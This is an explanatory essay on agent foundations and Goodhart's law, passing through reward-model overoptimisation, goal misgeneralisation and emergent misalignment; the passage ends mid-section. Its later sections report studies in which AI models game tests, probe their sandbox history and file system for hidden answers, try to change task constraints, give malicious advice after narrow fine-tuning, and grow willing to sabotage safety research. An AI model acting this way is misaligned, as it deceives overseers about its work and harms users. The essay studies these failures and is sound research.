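# Why formal concepts of agency must survive strong optimisation and unfamiliar conditions if they are to align advanced AI

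## The claim, its five premises and the terms it uses

Agent foundations is a branch of AI alignment research. Its researchers look for mathematical accounts of agents, goals, world models and optimisation that they hope will help engineers build very capable AI systems that do what people want. The label goes back to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. MIRI's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* describes the work as developing "the basic conceptual tools and theory" for engineering robustly beneficial systems.

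The research rests on the contested claim that people's working notions of what a goal is, or of what it means for a machine to accept correction, are inadequate for a system far more capable than people. Those notions work well enough on the systems and situations that people have checked. But the claim is that researchers must replace them with mathematical definitions that keep their intended meaning when a far more capable system optimises for them or meets untested conditions. On this view, training a system, watching for bad behaviour and correcting it is no substitute for the theory.

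### The terms

In this literature, an agent is a system that selects its actions by how well they serve some goal, or that behaves as if it did. MIRI (2015) sketches an agent that builds a world model, an internal representation of its surroundings that it refines from observation. The agent uses this model to predict the outcomes of various plans, ranks those outcomes, and carries out a plan that leads to a high-ranked one. Real systems blur these steps together, since no sensible planner predicts the effects of an obviously bad plan in detail. But a system that did nothing like this would struggle to steer events.

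A utility function is a way to write the ranking down: it assigns each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Because outcomes are uncertain, the textbook agent compares actions by expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by how probable each outcome is:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o), with the sum running over the possible outcomes o of action a.

Say a delivery robot can take a short road or a long one. The short road gives it a 70% chance of arriving on time (utility 10) and a 30% chance of getting stuck (utility 0), for an expected utility of 7. On the long road it will certainly arrive a little late (utility 8), so the robot takes the long road.

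Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, define a superintelligence, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's words, as a system "smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". They call a smarter-than-human system aligned if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) defines the alignment problem more narrowly, as creating agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions. An agent that carries out a user's harmful intentions would meet the second definition but not the first, though the argument for theory is the same under either.

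In machine learning, a system learns its behaviour from examples. The training distribution is the range of cases those examples come from, together with how often each kind of case occurs.

### Good and bad labels

In *Why Agent Foundations?*, John Wentworth (2022) explains the case for theory by starting from an alignment scheme he calls obvious and stupid. People label plans, actions or outcomes as good or bad, and developers train a system to do what earns the label "good". Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method for training chatbots, is one version of it. Wentworth sees two ways the scheme could go wrong even if the training is affordable and the system becomes excellent at earning the label.

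Labellers make mistakes, and training rewards the system for every mistake in its favour. For example, a household robot might learn to tidy rooms from labellers who judge its work by photographs. Pushing everything under the bed gets the same label as putting everything away, and it's quicker, so the robot learns to make rooms look tidy to the labellers.

Even if the labellers are perfect and check under every bed, the robot can still learn the wrong goal, because several goals may fit the same labels. If every training room held only toys and laundry, "clear the floor of objects" and "tidy the room" would have led to identical labels. The difference would matter once a toddler was on the floor, because a robot pursuing the first goal might clear the toddler away too. Wentworth compares this to human evolution, which selected people for reproductive fitness but produced people who use condoms.

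Both failures look like success at first, and in familiar settings they may do little damage. They become serious when a powerful system optimises strongly for whatever it has learned, because a proxy for what people want then tends to diverge from what they actually want (Goodhart's law).

### The five premises

Spelled out, the reasoning from examples like this to the need for theory goes as follows.

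1. An alignment method relies on some concept of agency, such as a goal, a value, an optimiser or the acceptance of correction.
2. A very capable system carries that concept into cases unlike those where people checked it.
3. A concept that tracked its target only in the checked cases fails in the new ones.
4. The failure will not show in time, or clearly enough, for people to repair it by trial.
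5. Formal concepts that do hold up exist, and researchers can find them soon enough.

Therefore researchers need the theory before anyone builds a superintelligence.

The concept in the labelling scheme is goodness, which is expressed only in the labellers' verdicts. Those verdicts may have been sound for every room in the training set. But a far more capable system finds plans that no labeller has seen, and for those plans the verdicts, or the goal the system learned from them, no longer match what people meant by goodness.

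Training a system only to imitate people, with the aim of leaving it without goals, doesn't avoid the first premise, because checking that it has no goals requires a concept of a goal.

Premise 4 separates the argument from ordinary engineering caution. Engineers routinely work with partly correct concepts and learn from the failures that result. If misaligned systems failed visibly and did little harm, developers could learn from them in the same way, and premises 1 to 3 would describe only a nuisance. The argument therefore depends on failures that stay hidden or that leave nobody able to fix them.

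Without premise 5, the other four amount to a warning without a remedy. Someone who accepted the warning but thought the mathematics hopeless, or decades too slow, would have a reason to oppose building superintelligence at all and no particular reason to fund agent foundations.

### Necessary, or merely useful

People defend two versions of the conclusion and often shift between them. The strong version is that nobody will align a superintelligence without theory, and the weak version is that theory makes success more likely.

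Wentworth opens with the strong version of the claim, setting out to explain why some researchers expect no substantive progress on alignment until someone answers the foundational questions about agency. A commenter on the forum post *Agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy* argues that something like agent foundations will be necessary because nobody can do empirical work on a superintelligence that doesn't exist. The lack of a superintelligence doesn't by itself show this. Experiments on today's systems do give only indirect evidence about a superintelligence, but nobody has checked a theory of agency against one either, so the missing experiments are a reason to be less confident in every method, including theory.

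Wentworth's position is softer than his opening suggests. He grants that people might stumble on a technique that works, as they did with the one-time pad, a cipher that seemed intuitively secure long before anyone could prove it. But he worries that without the theory, nobody could tell such a technique from one that looks fine but fails. In *The Plan*, an earlier post, he also accepts an unfinished theory. He expects even partial progress on fundamental understanding to be worth far more than extra effort elsewhere. If time ran short, he would spend the last 18 to 24 months building the best system that the available understanding allowed.

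How likely the premises need to be depends on which version of the claim they are meant to support. If each of the five has an 80% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, there is about a 33% chance that all five are true. That is far too low to call theory necessary, but it might be enough to justify a research bet if the stakes are as high as claimed and few other people are working on the problem.

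### From the 2014 agenda to Wentworth

MIRI published the programme's founding statement, a technical research agenda, on 23 December 2014 and announced it in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). In the agenda, Soares and Fallenstein pose three challenges: to create an agent that reliably pursues the goals its designers give it, to specify beneficial goals formally, and to make sure the agent cooperates while its programmers fix their inevitable early mistakes.

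They argue that testing alone can't settle whether a design meets these challenges. Their main example is a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that breeds and selects candidate designs, to evolve an oscillator circuit. The resulting circuit used the tracks on its circuit board as a radio and amplified a signal from nearby computers. The algorithm could never have found that solution on a simulated board that included only the features the designers thought relevant, and no test on such a board would have revealed the possibility. The experiment is good evidence against trusting tests in simplified settings, but weaker evidence for relying on theory, because a theorem about the simplified board would have left out the radio as well.

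The agenda also contains an earlier version of the labelling example. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a training set that labels many observations of happy humans as good and many of suffering humans as bad. The simplest rule that fits the data may be that people value human-shaped things with happy expressions, and a system that learned this rule might build animatronic dolls.

Besides testing, they want a formal understanding of two things: precisely what problem the system is meant to solve, and precisely why this practical system can be expected to solve it. The second has to wait until the system exists, so they propose to start with the first. Their model is computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game; in 1950 Claude Shannon described how one could, by searching back through a tree of possible moves. No practical program examines the full tree,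 but they doubt that anyone could justify confidence in a chess program's shortcuts without the idea of a full tree. The comparison makes the research programme look somewhat more promising than it is, because chess has exact rules and an exact definition of winning, and the lack of anything similar for human values is a large part of the problem.

The call for theory to come first weakened slightly between versions. The original says that in safety-critical applications it is "crucial that the theory come first". In the revised text, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, the same sentence calls only for "certain theoretical insights" to come first, although the closing discussion still makes theory-first the goal. Both versions let designers hand part of the work to early smarter-than-human systems, provided that people can trust the research those systems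 do, so even the founding document does not require a complete theory in advance. Some readers still thought the requirement was too strong. A commenter on the forum post *MIRI's technical research agenda* doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety ahead of the capability, and expected the two to evolve together.

Wentworth adopted the same aim but asked different questions. He writes in *The Plan* that MIRI's researchers mostly asked how to build an AI with particular desirable properties, such as values that stay fixed while the system rewrites itself. He instead wants to understand agent-like systems in general, including bacteria, cats, markets and neural networks. He thinks a general theory will be easier to find, because there are so many examples in nature and the economy to check it against, and more useful, because it is more likely to apply to new kinds of system.

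### From values to apples

The labelling example suggests that some concepts are missing. A formal account of human values would help with mistaken labels, and so might an account of a substitute for values, such as corrigibility, an AI system's disposition to accept correction. For the robot that learned the wrong goal from perfect labels, developers would need a formal account of optimisers and goals so that they could look inside a trained system and check what it is pursuing. Wentworth reports that people who look for any of these accounts soon end up working on world models and abstraction instead. The reason isn't obvious, since a search for a theory of values sounds as if it should lead to moral philosophy.

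Wentworth illustrates the route with an invented conversation. A philosopher starts to describe a case in which Alice and Bob both want the same apple, but an alignment researcher interrupts to ask what "wanting" is, mathematically, and they never get to the ethics. The philosopher offers a utility function. Other things equal, Alice accepts trades that get her the apple and refuses trades that lose it. The researcher, who is trying to write this as a program, asks what the function takes as its input. The standard answer is variables in Alice's world model. But then something must make one of those variables be about the apple, rather than just a number that goes up when her eyes register something round and red. If Alice is to want an actual apple, the theory must include an account of what an actual apple is and how a variable in her head corresponds to it.

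In a toy program, a programmer could define an apple as an object with a single property, its owner, give Alice a utility of 1 when she is the owner, and move on to the dispute. This works because the apple is nothing more than the programmer's variable. It stops working once a system has to build its own model of the world from raw observations, because nobody has told the system which part of that model is the apple.

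MIRI makes the same point with a harder case, a computer the size of Jupiter whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms. Programmers know in principle how to write a program that, with unlimited computing power, maximises a score it receives from outside. The program tries every hypothesis that fits its observations, uses each one to predict scores without examining its contents, and picks the actions with the highest predicted score. But the amount of diamond isn't supplied from outside, so the program has to find the carbon atoms in its own world model, and it has to keep finding them after it discovers that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. MIRI wrote in 2015 that nobody knew how to do this even by brute force.

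So the utility function, which seemed to hold the values, can't be written until we can say how a high-level object such as an apple or a diamond relates to the low-level parts that make it up. Wentworth calls this the problem of abstraction. In *The Plan* he puts it first because so many other questions depend on it, including whether a trained network contains an agent and whether an AI's notion of "tree" matches the human one. His 2025 update to *The Plan* still treats abstraction as the main bottleneck and describes the search for the next piece of the theory as wide open.

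## How optimisation pressure breaks a proxy

*Why Agent Foundations?* illustrates Goodhart's law with a story about a Soviet nail factory. Planners rewarded the factory for the number of nails it produced, and within a few years it was making huge numbers of tiny, useless nails. When the planners rewarded total weight instead, the factory made nails that were more like lumps of steel. Both measures had presumably tracked useful output well enough until the factory's rewards depended on them.

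According to premise 3, the concepts people use to align AI will fail in much the same way once a very capable system applies them to unfamiliar cases. But some proxies survive heavy optimisation with little damage. The outcome depends on how hard the system optimises, how large the proxy's errors can get and whether the system can reach the cases where those errors are large.

### Measuring optimisation pressure

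The simplest way to apply optimisation pressure is best-of-n selection, which means producing n options, scoring each on the proxy and keeping the highest scorer. Each doubling of n adds one bit of pressure, so choosing the best of n options applies log2 n bits, or about 10 bits for 1,000 options and 20 for a million.

Machine learning researchers more often use Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the selected behaviour has moved from the unselected behaviour. If Q(x) is the probability of an output x before selection and P(x) is its probability afterwards, then

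KL = Σ P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x)).

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The two measures are closely related. Suppose someone drew only from the top 1/n of the original options. Each of those would become n times as likely as before, so the KL divergence would be exactly log n, the same quantity as the bit count in different units. Best-of-n selection moves the distribution slightly less, because the winner sometimes comes from outside that top slice. An option that beats a fraction u of all the options becomes n × u^(n−1) times as likely, and averaging the logarithm of that ratio over the winners gives

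KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

For the best of 1,000 this comes to 5.9 nats, or 8.5 bits. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses this formula in its experiments on language models but warns against using KL to compare different methods of optimisation. Some changes to a model's behaviour raise KL without affecting any score, while a small, well-aimed change can matter a great deal. In the paper's experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n selection.

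### Ordinary errors and enormous ones

Suppose each option has a true value V and a proxy score equal to V plus an error X, where V and X are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Among 1,000 such options, the best one has an expected true value of about 3.24. Proxy scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the highest is expected to be about 3.24 × √2 = 4.58. Because value and error vary equally, each accounts on average for half of a high score, so the option with the highest score has an expected true value of about 2.29.

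| Options | Bits | KL (nats) | Winner's proxy score | Winner's true value | Value of the truly best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 5.9 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 12.8 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

As selection gets stronger, the proxy overstates the winner's value by a growing margin, but the winners still get better. When the variances differ, true value accounts for a share Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)) of a high score. A noisier proxy makes this share smaller, but never zero. This kind of noise makes optimisation wasteful and disappointing, but not dangerous.

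The result changes if errors are occasionally enormous. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. For example, the true value might still be normally distributed while the error follows a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, whose density falls roughly as 1/x⁴ for large x.

An option can reach a proxy score of 10 with a true value of 5 and an error of 5, or with a true value of 0 and an error of 10. If true value and error are both normally distributed, the first combination is about 70 billion times as likely as the second. If the error is heavy-tailed instead, the second is almost 20,000 times as likely as the first. With heavy-tailed error, an option that scores 10 has an expected true value of about 0.4, and one that scores 100 has an expected true value of about 0.04. As selection gets stronger, the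 winner's expected true value first rises and then falls back towards zero, which is the average without any selection.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. They assume that true value and error are independent, that true value has a finite average and a sufficiently lighter tail than the error, and that the error is heavy-tailed in a slightly stronger sense than the one above. Then, as the required proxy score rises without limit, the expected true value of the options that pass approaches the average over all options. If the error's tail instead shrinks faster than any exponential and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value of the options that pass grows without limit.

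*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also finds that the tail of the discrepancy determines the outcome. It distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, where over-optimising the measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong one, where it is harmful. The theorem about selection describes the weak law, despite the word "catastrophic". As long as the errors are independent of true value, selecting for a high score can't make the expected result worse than the average option. Selection does harm only if high scores come at the expense of what people value.

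Heavy tails also undermine a common safeguard. Developers who train chatbots from human feedback usually build a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, and then train the chatbot to score well on it. They add a penalty for KL divergence from the original chatbot, to keep the new one in the range where the reward model is accurate. But suppose a chatbot gives its usual answers 999 times in 1,000 and once gives an answer that the reward model mistakenly scores at 10,000. Its average score rises by 10. If errors have the 1/x⁴ tail, the original chatbot would already have given such an answer about once in a trillion attempts, so the change adds only about 0.02 nats to the KL divergence. With normal errors, it would add tens of thousands of nats.

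Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly didn't find them. When the larger model, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 pieces of text from an ordinary chatbot, the rewards were approximately normal. They also searched for text with extreme rewards. If a chatbot produced the highest-scoring text from that search 1% of the time, it would move about 13 nats from its original behaviour and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. These results are reassuring, but a light-tailed reward only suggests a light-tailed error, and the researchers think that real errors probably depend on true value.

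### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts Goodhart failures into four kinds by what breaks the link between proxy and goal.

Regressional failure happens because anyone who selects on an imperfect measure also selects for its errors, as in the example with normal errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an account of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on, gives the case of a basketball team that picks players by height alone. Tall players tend to be better, but the tallest candidate probably isn't the best player. The paper treats this as the easiest kind of failure to overcome, because Bayesian reasoning can discount high scores by the expected error. The discount corrects people's expectations, but it changes their choice only if some scores are noisier than others. In the example with normal errors, it would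 halve every score and leave the same option on top.

In extremal failure, optimisation pushes the proxy into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speeds it was built for. Someone who estimates storm damage from its readings may do well for years and then badly underestimate the worst storm. *Embedded Agency* describes this mechanism as especially scary because the change can be sharp and come with little or no warning. Extremal failure therefore best fits premise 4, that failures won't show in time for people to repair them.

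Causal failure comes from intervening in the world. An energy company might choose a site for windmills because of its high winds, but if it builds enough of them, they slow the wind. The original measurements were correct, but building the windmills made them obsolete.

Adversarial failure requires another agent with its own goals. British authorities in colonial India supposedly offered a bounty for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it. An AI system that understood how its overseers scored its work, and wanted something else, would have a similar opportunity and incentive to game the score. Best-of-n selection from a fixed set of options involves no such agent, so the mathematics of the previous examples may understate how badly a capable system could distort a proxy.

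### Leaving out something people value

A proxy can also perfectly measure some of the things people value and omit the rest. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this case as a person giving a robot an incomplete list of what matters.

One of their examples is a system that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being equally. Space and users' attention are scarce, so the squares of the four amounts can sum to at most 100. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement.

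Say the site starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 units each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 16. At first the system may well raise this total, which peaks at 20 when there are 5 units of each. But the proxy can still go higher, so the system continues until it has about 7.07 units each of revenue and engagement and none of the other two. The total is then 14.1, lower than at the start.

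The loss ends there only because attributes in this version can't fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that under certain conditions the loss has no limit. Their model assumes that people always prefer more of each attribute, that increasing any attribute uses up scarce resources, and that the robot eventually pushes the proxy as high as it can go. Under these assumptions, utility will fall below any given level if an omitted attribute can drop far enough and if, for every level of utility, the achievable states at or above that level form a closed and bounded set.

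The further condition is that gains in one attribute can't make up for unlimited losses in another. Suppose people valued only the sum of two attributes, and that sum couldn't exceed 10. An outcome of 1,010 and −1,000 would be as good as 5 and 5, so a robot that ignored the second attribute need not do any harm. Human values are probably not like this, since few people would accept ever worse health for ever more money. If returns diminish quickly enough, the condition holds and leaving an attribute out of the proxy is ruinous. The condition is also necessary, because without it the robot can maximise at least one incomplete proxy while utility keeps returning to a tolerable level.

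This result supports premise 3 more strongly than the earlier ones, because the proxy causes real harm even though it measures the things it covers without error. But it doesn't establish premise 4. In the same model, people gain from the robot if they can revise its objective at regular intervals as the omitted attributes run short, even if the robot behaves as badly as each objective allows. The outcome then depends on whether people notice the shortage in time and can still change the objective.

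### A proxy that is close everywhere

It's tempting to conclude that any gap between proxy and goal becomes fatal under enough optimisation. That is false, and the proof is short. Let U(x) be the true value of option x and P(x) its proxy score, and suppose that the two never differ by more than e. Let x* be the option with the highest true value and x′ the option with the highest proxy score. Then

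U(x′) ≥ P(x′) − e ≥ P(x*) − e ≥ U(x*) − 2e.

The first step holds because the proxy overrates x′ by at most e. The second holds because x′ has the highest proxy score. The third holds because the proxy underrates x* by at most e. So maximising the proxy loses at most 2e of true value, however many options there are and however well the system searches them. If a proxy on a 100-point scale is never off by more than half a point, a perfect optimiser will lose at most one point.

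Wentworth gives this argument in reply to a commenter who doubted that real designs could match a mathematical ideal exactly. He concludes that Goodhart problems come from poor generalisation, not from approximation. In real cases of Goodhart's law, the proxy is roughly right in one region but not even roughly right outside it. A formal concept of a goal or of accepting correction could therefore be inexact and still good enough, which makes the search for one somewhat less hopeless.

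The condition is still demanding, because "everywhere" includes options that nobody has checked, and accuracy on average isn't enough. Suppose a proxy is exact for 999 options in 1,000 and wildly overrates the other one. It would look excellent in a test, but a best-of-1,000 search would include at least one overrated option about 63% of the time, and would then select it.

The proof shows that the two kinds of error aren't equally dangerous. Overrating any option can cause trouble, while underrating matters only if it affects the best option. A proxy could badly underrate every strange plan and still lead to good results, as long as it scored one excellent ordinary plan correctly. This makes caution about unfamiliar options an easier goal than accuracy about them, although someone still has to define which options count as unfamiliar. Two further replies are that people could limit how hard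 a system optimises, and that a system with good values wouldn't optimise against those values. If either is right, the search might never reach the bad regions.

### Over-optimised reward models

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured the effect in language models of the GPT-3 generation. Collecting enough human judgements to check a reward model's scores at every level of optimisation would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on this "gold" model's comparisons of pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n selection or by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

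The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score:

- best-of-n selection: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α determines how much early optimisation helps, and β determines how fast over-optimisation reduces the gain. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. The researchers chose this curve after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

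Larger proxies had smaller values of β, meaning less over-optimisation, and more training data also reduced it. Penalising KL divergence had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. A language model with 6 billion parameters reached its peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

Normally distributed, independent errors can't explain the fall, because the gold score would then keep rising with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to extremal failure. For example, longer answers might be better throughout the training data, so the proxy learns to reward length and the language model writes answers far longer than anyone wants. They don't think their models were capable enough for adversarial failure, and they advise caution about extrapolating the curves to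 models that are. The experiment also leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want, since the gold model is right by definition.

The fall was visible only because the researchers had the gold score. A developer who watched only the proxy would have seen steady improvement. In practice, developers can collect some fresh human judgements during training and use them to retrain the proxy. Gao and colleagues estimate that retraining it k times at even intervals increases the final gold score under reinforcement learning by βd log k, provided that α and β stay the same from round to round. On this estimate, repeated correction helps considerably against extremal failure but does not reduce the part of the gap that comes from ordinary noise.

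The pattern also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve found for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences. The study used GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) study how much optimisation a given amount of feedback can support. They treat answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and prove two ceilings on the gain in true reward. With a KL budget of K nats, the first ceiling is σ√(2K). For the best of 1,000 options, this is 3.44, slightly above the 3.24 that the truly best option scored in the earlier example. With M comparisons as training data, the second ceiling grows roughly as the square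 root of log M. Optimising much beyond a KL budget of about log M therefore gains little and risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

The second ceiling rises so slowly that doubling it would require raising the number of comparisons, M, to roughly its fourth power, for example from 1,000 to a trillion. Aouad and colleagues tested this prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. With noise-free labels, the square root of log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gain. For the smallest proxy, log M fit almost as well, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for that exact formula.

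This makes it less likely that developers can make a reward model safe for strong optimisation just by collecting more labels of the same kind. But the theory assumes that developers choose all the comparisons in advance. Labelling the outputs that an optimised model produces might help much more.

### Reward hacking in current models

For many current systems the proxy is an automatic check. For example, developers train coding agents on tasks from real software projects and reward them when their code passes hidden tests. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) defines reward hacking as taking shortcuts that satisfy a task's formal requirements but violate its intended objective. The heavy-tail theorems have little bearing here, because the code either passes or fails and no score can be extreme. But a successful cheat earns the same reward as a genuine fix, so the proxy is wrong by the full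 value of the task whenever a cheat succeeds. When the genuine fix is hard to find, optimisation will tend to favour the cheat.

Measured rates of reward hacking vary widely. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tests language models that can use tools, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 exploited none of the tasks, GPT-4o exploited 0.9%, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero exploited 13.9%, the highest rate. DeepSeek-R1-Zero and OpenAI's o1 sometimes tried to change a task's constraints, especially in harder variants. The two Claude models also completed more than 86% of the tasks, so their low rate of hacking didn't mean poor performance. However, most of these models are at least a generation behind the current ones.

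Newer models still seem to have this problem. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave coding models from several developers 20 difficult tasks from three large open-source projects, including Linux. The models worked in a sandbox without network access, and Gui removed all later versions of the code from the project's history, so there was no answer to find. Nearly every model still looked for one. They searched the project's history for the official fix, then the raw storage beneath that history, and then the rest of the file system for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests. They did this mostly on the hardest tasks, often after an honest attempt had stalled.

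Gui thinks the models learned the shortcut in training environments that leaked the answers. That would be an example of Goodhart's law in training, but Gui tested only the finished models, so the experiment doesn't show how they acquired the habit. Gui also chose the tasks for their difficulty, so the results don't measure how often models cheat in everyday work. Some of the commands counted as cheating, such as listing installed software, can also have innocent uses. The finding that models look for leaked answers when they get stuck still seems sound, though whether such habits spread into other kinds of misbehaviour is a separate question.

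Hacking is hard to measure partly because somebody usually has to judge afterwards whether an agent cheated. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* avoids this by planting a known loophole in a task, so that a program can detect when an agent uses it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) extends the method to 89 coding environments and tests whether agents hack less when the prompt gives more detail about the planted loophole. Automatic detection should make hacking rates easier to compare between models, but it covers only planted loopholes, not the unforeseen ones that premise 4 concerns.

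## How concepts fail outside the cases they were checked on

A concept can fail under heavy optimisation, but it can also fail just because the cases have changed. A distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system learned from and the cases it is later used on.

The household robot from the labelling example could meet such a shift in several ways. Its owners might move to a house with a toddler. The robot might change the house, for example by bolting so many cupboards to the walls that the rooms no longer resembled any the labellers had judged. Or the house could stay the same while the robot's understanding of it improved. If the robot had sorted the world into toys, laundry and furniture, and then replaced those categories with a finer model of materials and shapes, its goal would refer to things its new model didn't contain.

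These changes can make a concept give a wrong answer, as when the robot treats the toddler as clutter. They can leave it with no answer, because nothing in the new model matches the thing it refers to. Or they can reveal that it has several possible extensions, which agree on every old case but disagree on the new ones. For example, if no training room ever had a half-finished jigsaw on the floor, more labels from the same rooms wouldn't settle whether to clear one away. A system could stop and ask if it noticed that it had no answer, or several, but a wrong answer would give it no such warning.

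### A coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids monsters and obstacles, and collects a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* to demonstrate goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. They trained an agent by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, usually ignoring the coin.

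The reward was correct, but "get the coin" and "go right" earned identical rewards in every training level, and "go right" was apparently easier to learn. This is the same problem the robot had with perfect labels, but in a real system.

In another experiment, the researchers trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. It's hard to call this a mistake, because nothing in the agent's training indicated whether colour or shape mattered.

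To separate a wrong goal from plain incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path τ that a system takes. One explanation is that the system is pursuing some goal, and the other is that it is following some arbitrary rule. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the system earns little reward in the new setting and, on average,

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ),

where p_agt is the probability of the path averaged over possible goals, and p_dev is its probability averaged over possible rules. In a small grid world, this test gave a probability of 99.99% that a system heading reliably for the goal's old location was pursuing a goal, and about 7% for a system that just got stuck. The researchers concede that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger worlds.

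Langosco and colleagues also found that the CoinRun agent had no single goal to misgeneralise. One trained part, the actor, chose moves, and another, the critic, estimated future reward. The critic gave the highest value to positions at the end wall, but when the researchers made that wall permeable, the actor walked through it all 114 times it got there. Anyone who had inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour. This gives some support to Wentworth's view that developers need a better account of goals before they can check what a trained system is pursuing. It isn't evidence of an inner optimiser, a goal-pursuing process that arises inside a trained system, and Langosco and colleagues don't claim that it is.

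The failure was also easy to fix. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which replicated the experiment, found that spreading the coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. But both fixes depended on somebody knowing which two goals to tell apart. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that went for the coin without receiving any reward information in the altered levels, although it still needed to continue learning from experience in them.

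### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Unlike the CoinRun agent, which started with no concepts, a language model has already learned a great many from human writing. A small amount of further training, known as fine-tuning, can therefore activate a much broader concept than the developers intended.

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python programs, answered with insecure code. This led the model to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course. So what the model learned seems to have depended on what the code implied about its author, as well as on the code itself.

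Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field they generated 6,000 questions and fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers. They tested the models on 44 unrelated prompts, counting a response as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical. A model trained on bad car advice was asked for quick ways to make money, and its suggestions included robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on correct advice did not cause this misalignment.

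To find out what had changed, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. From 2.1 million features, they picked out ten that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour. The most influential was active on text about morally bad characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

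Reinforcement learning had a similar effect in a different OpenAI model, even though it supplied only a score for each answer. Wang and colleagues think this points to a concept the model already had. The 2026 study of persona subspaces supports this view. It identified a small set of internal directions that existed before fine-tuning, and blocking them throughout training cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites a related explanation by Soligo and colleagues, that training finds the broad lesson more easily than the narrow one. If so, training produced "be a bad character" rather than "write insecure code" for much the same reason that it produced "go right" rather than "get the coin".

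Developers don't normally train models on deliberately bad advice, but they sometimes reward cheating by accident. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also became more willing to sabotage safety research and pursue harmful goals. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, replicated the main effect with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. They used reinforcement learning to train the model on 103 coding problems whose tests they had made incorrect, so an honest solution would usually fail. The prompt hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before any test ran. They did five training runs for each condition.

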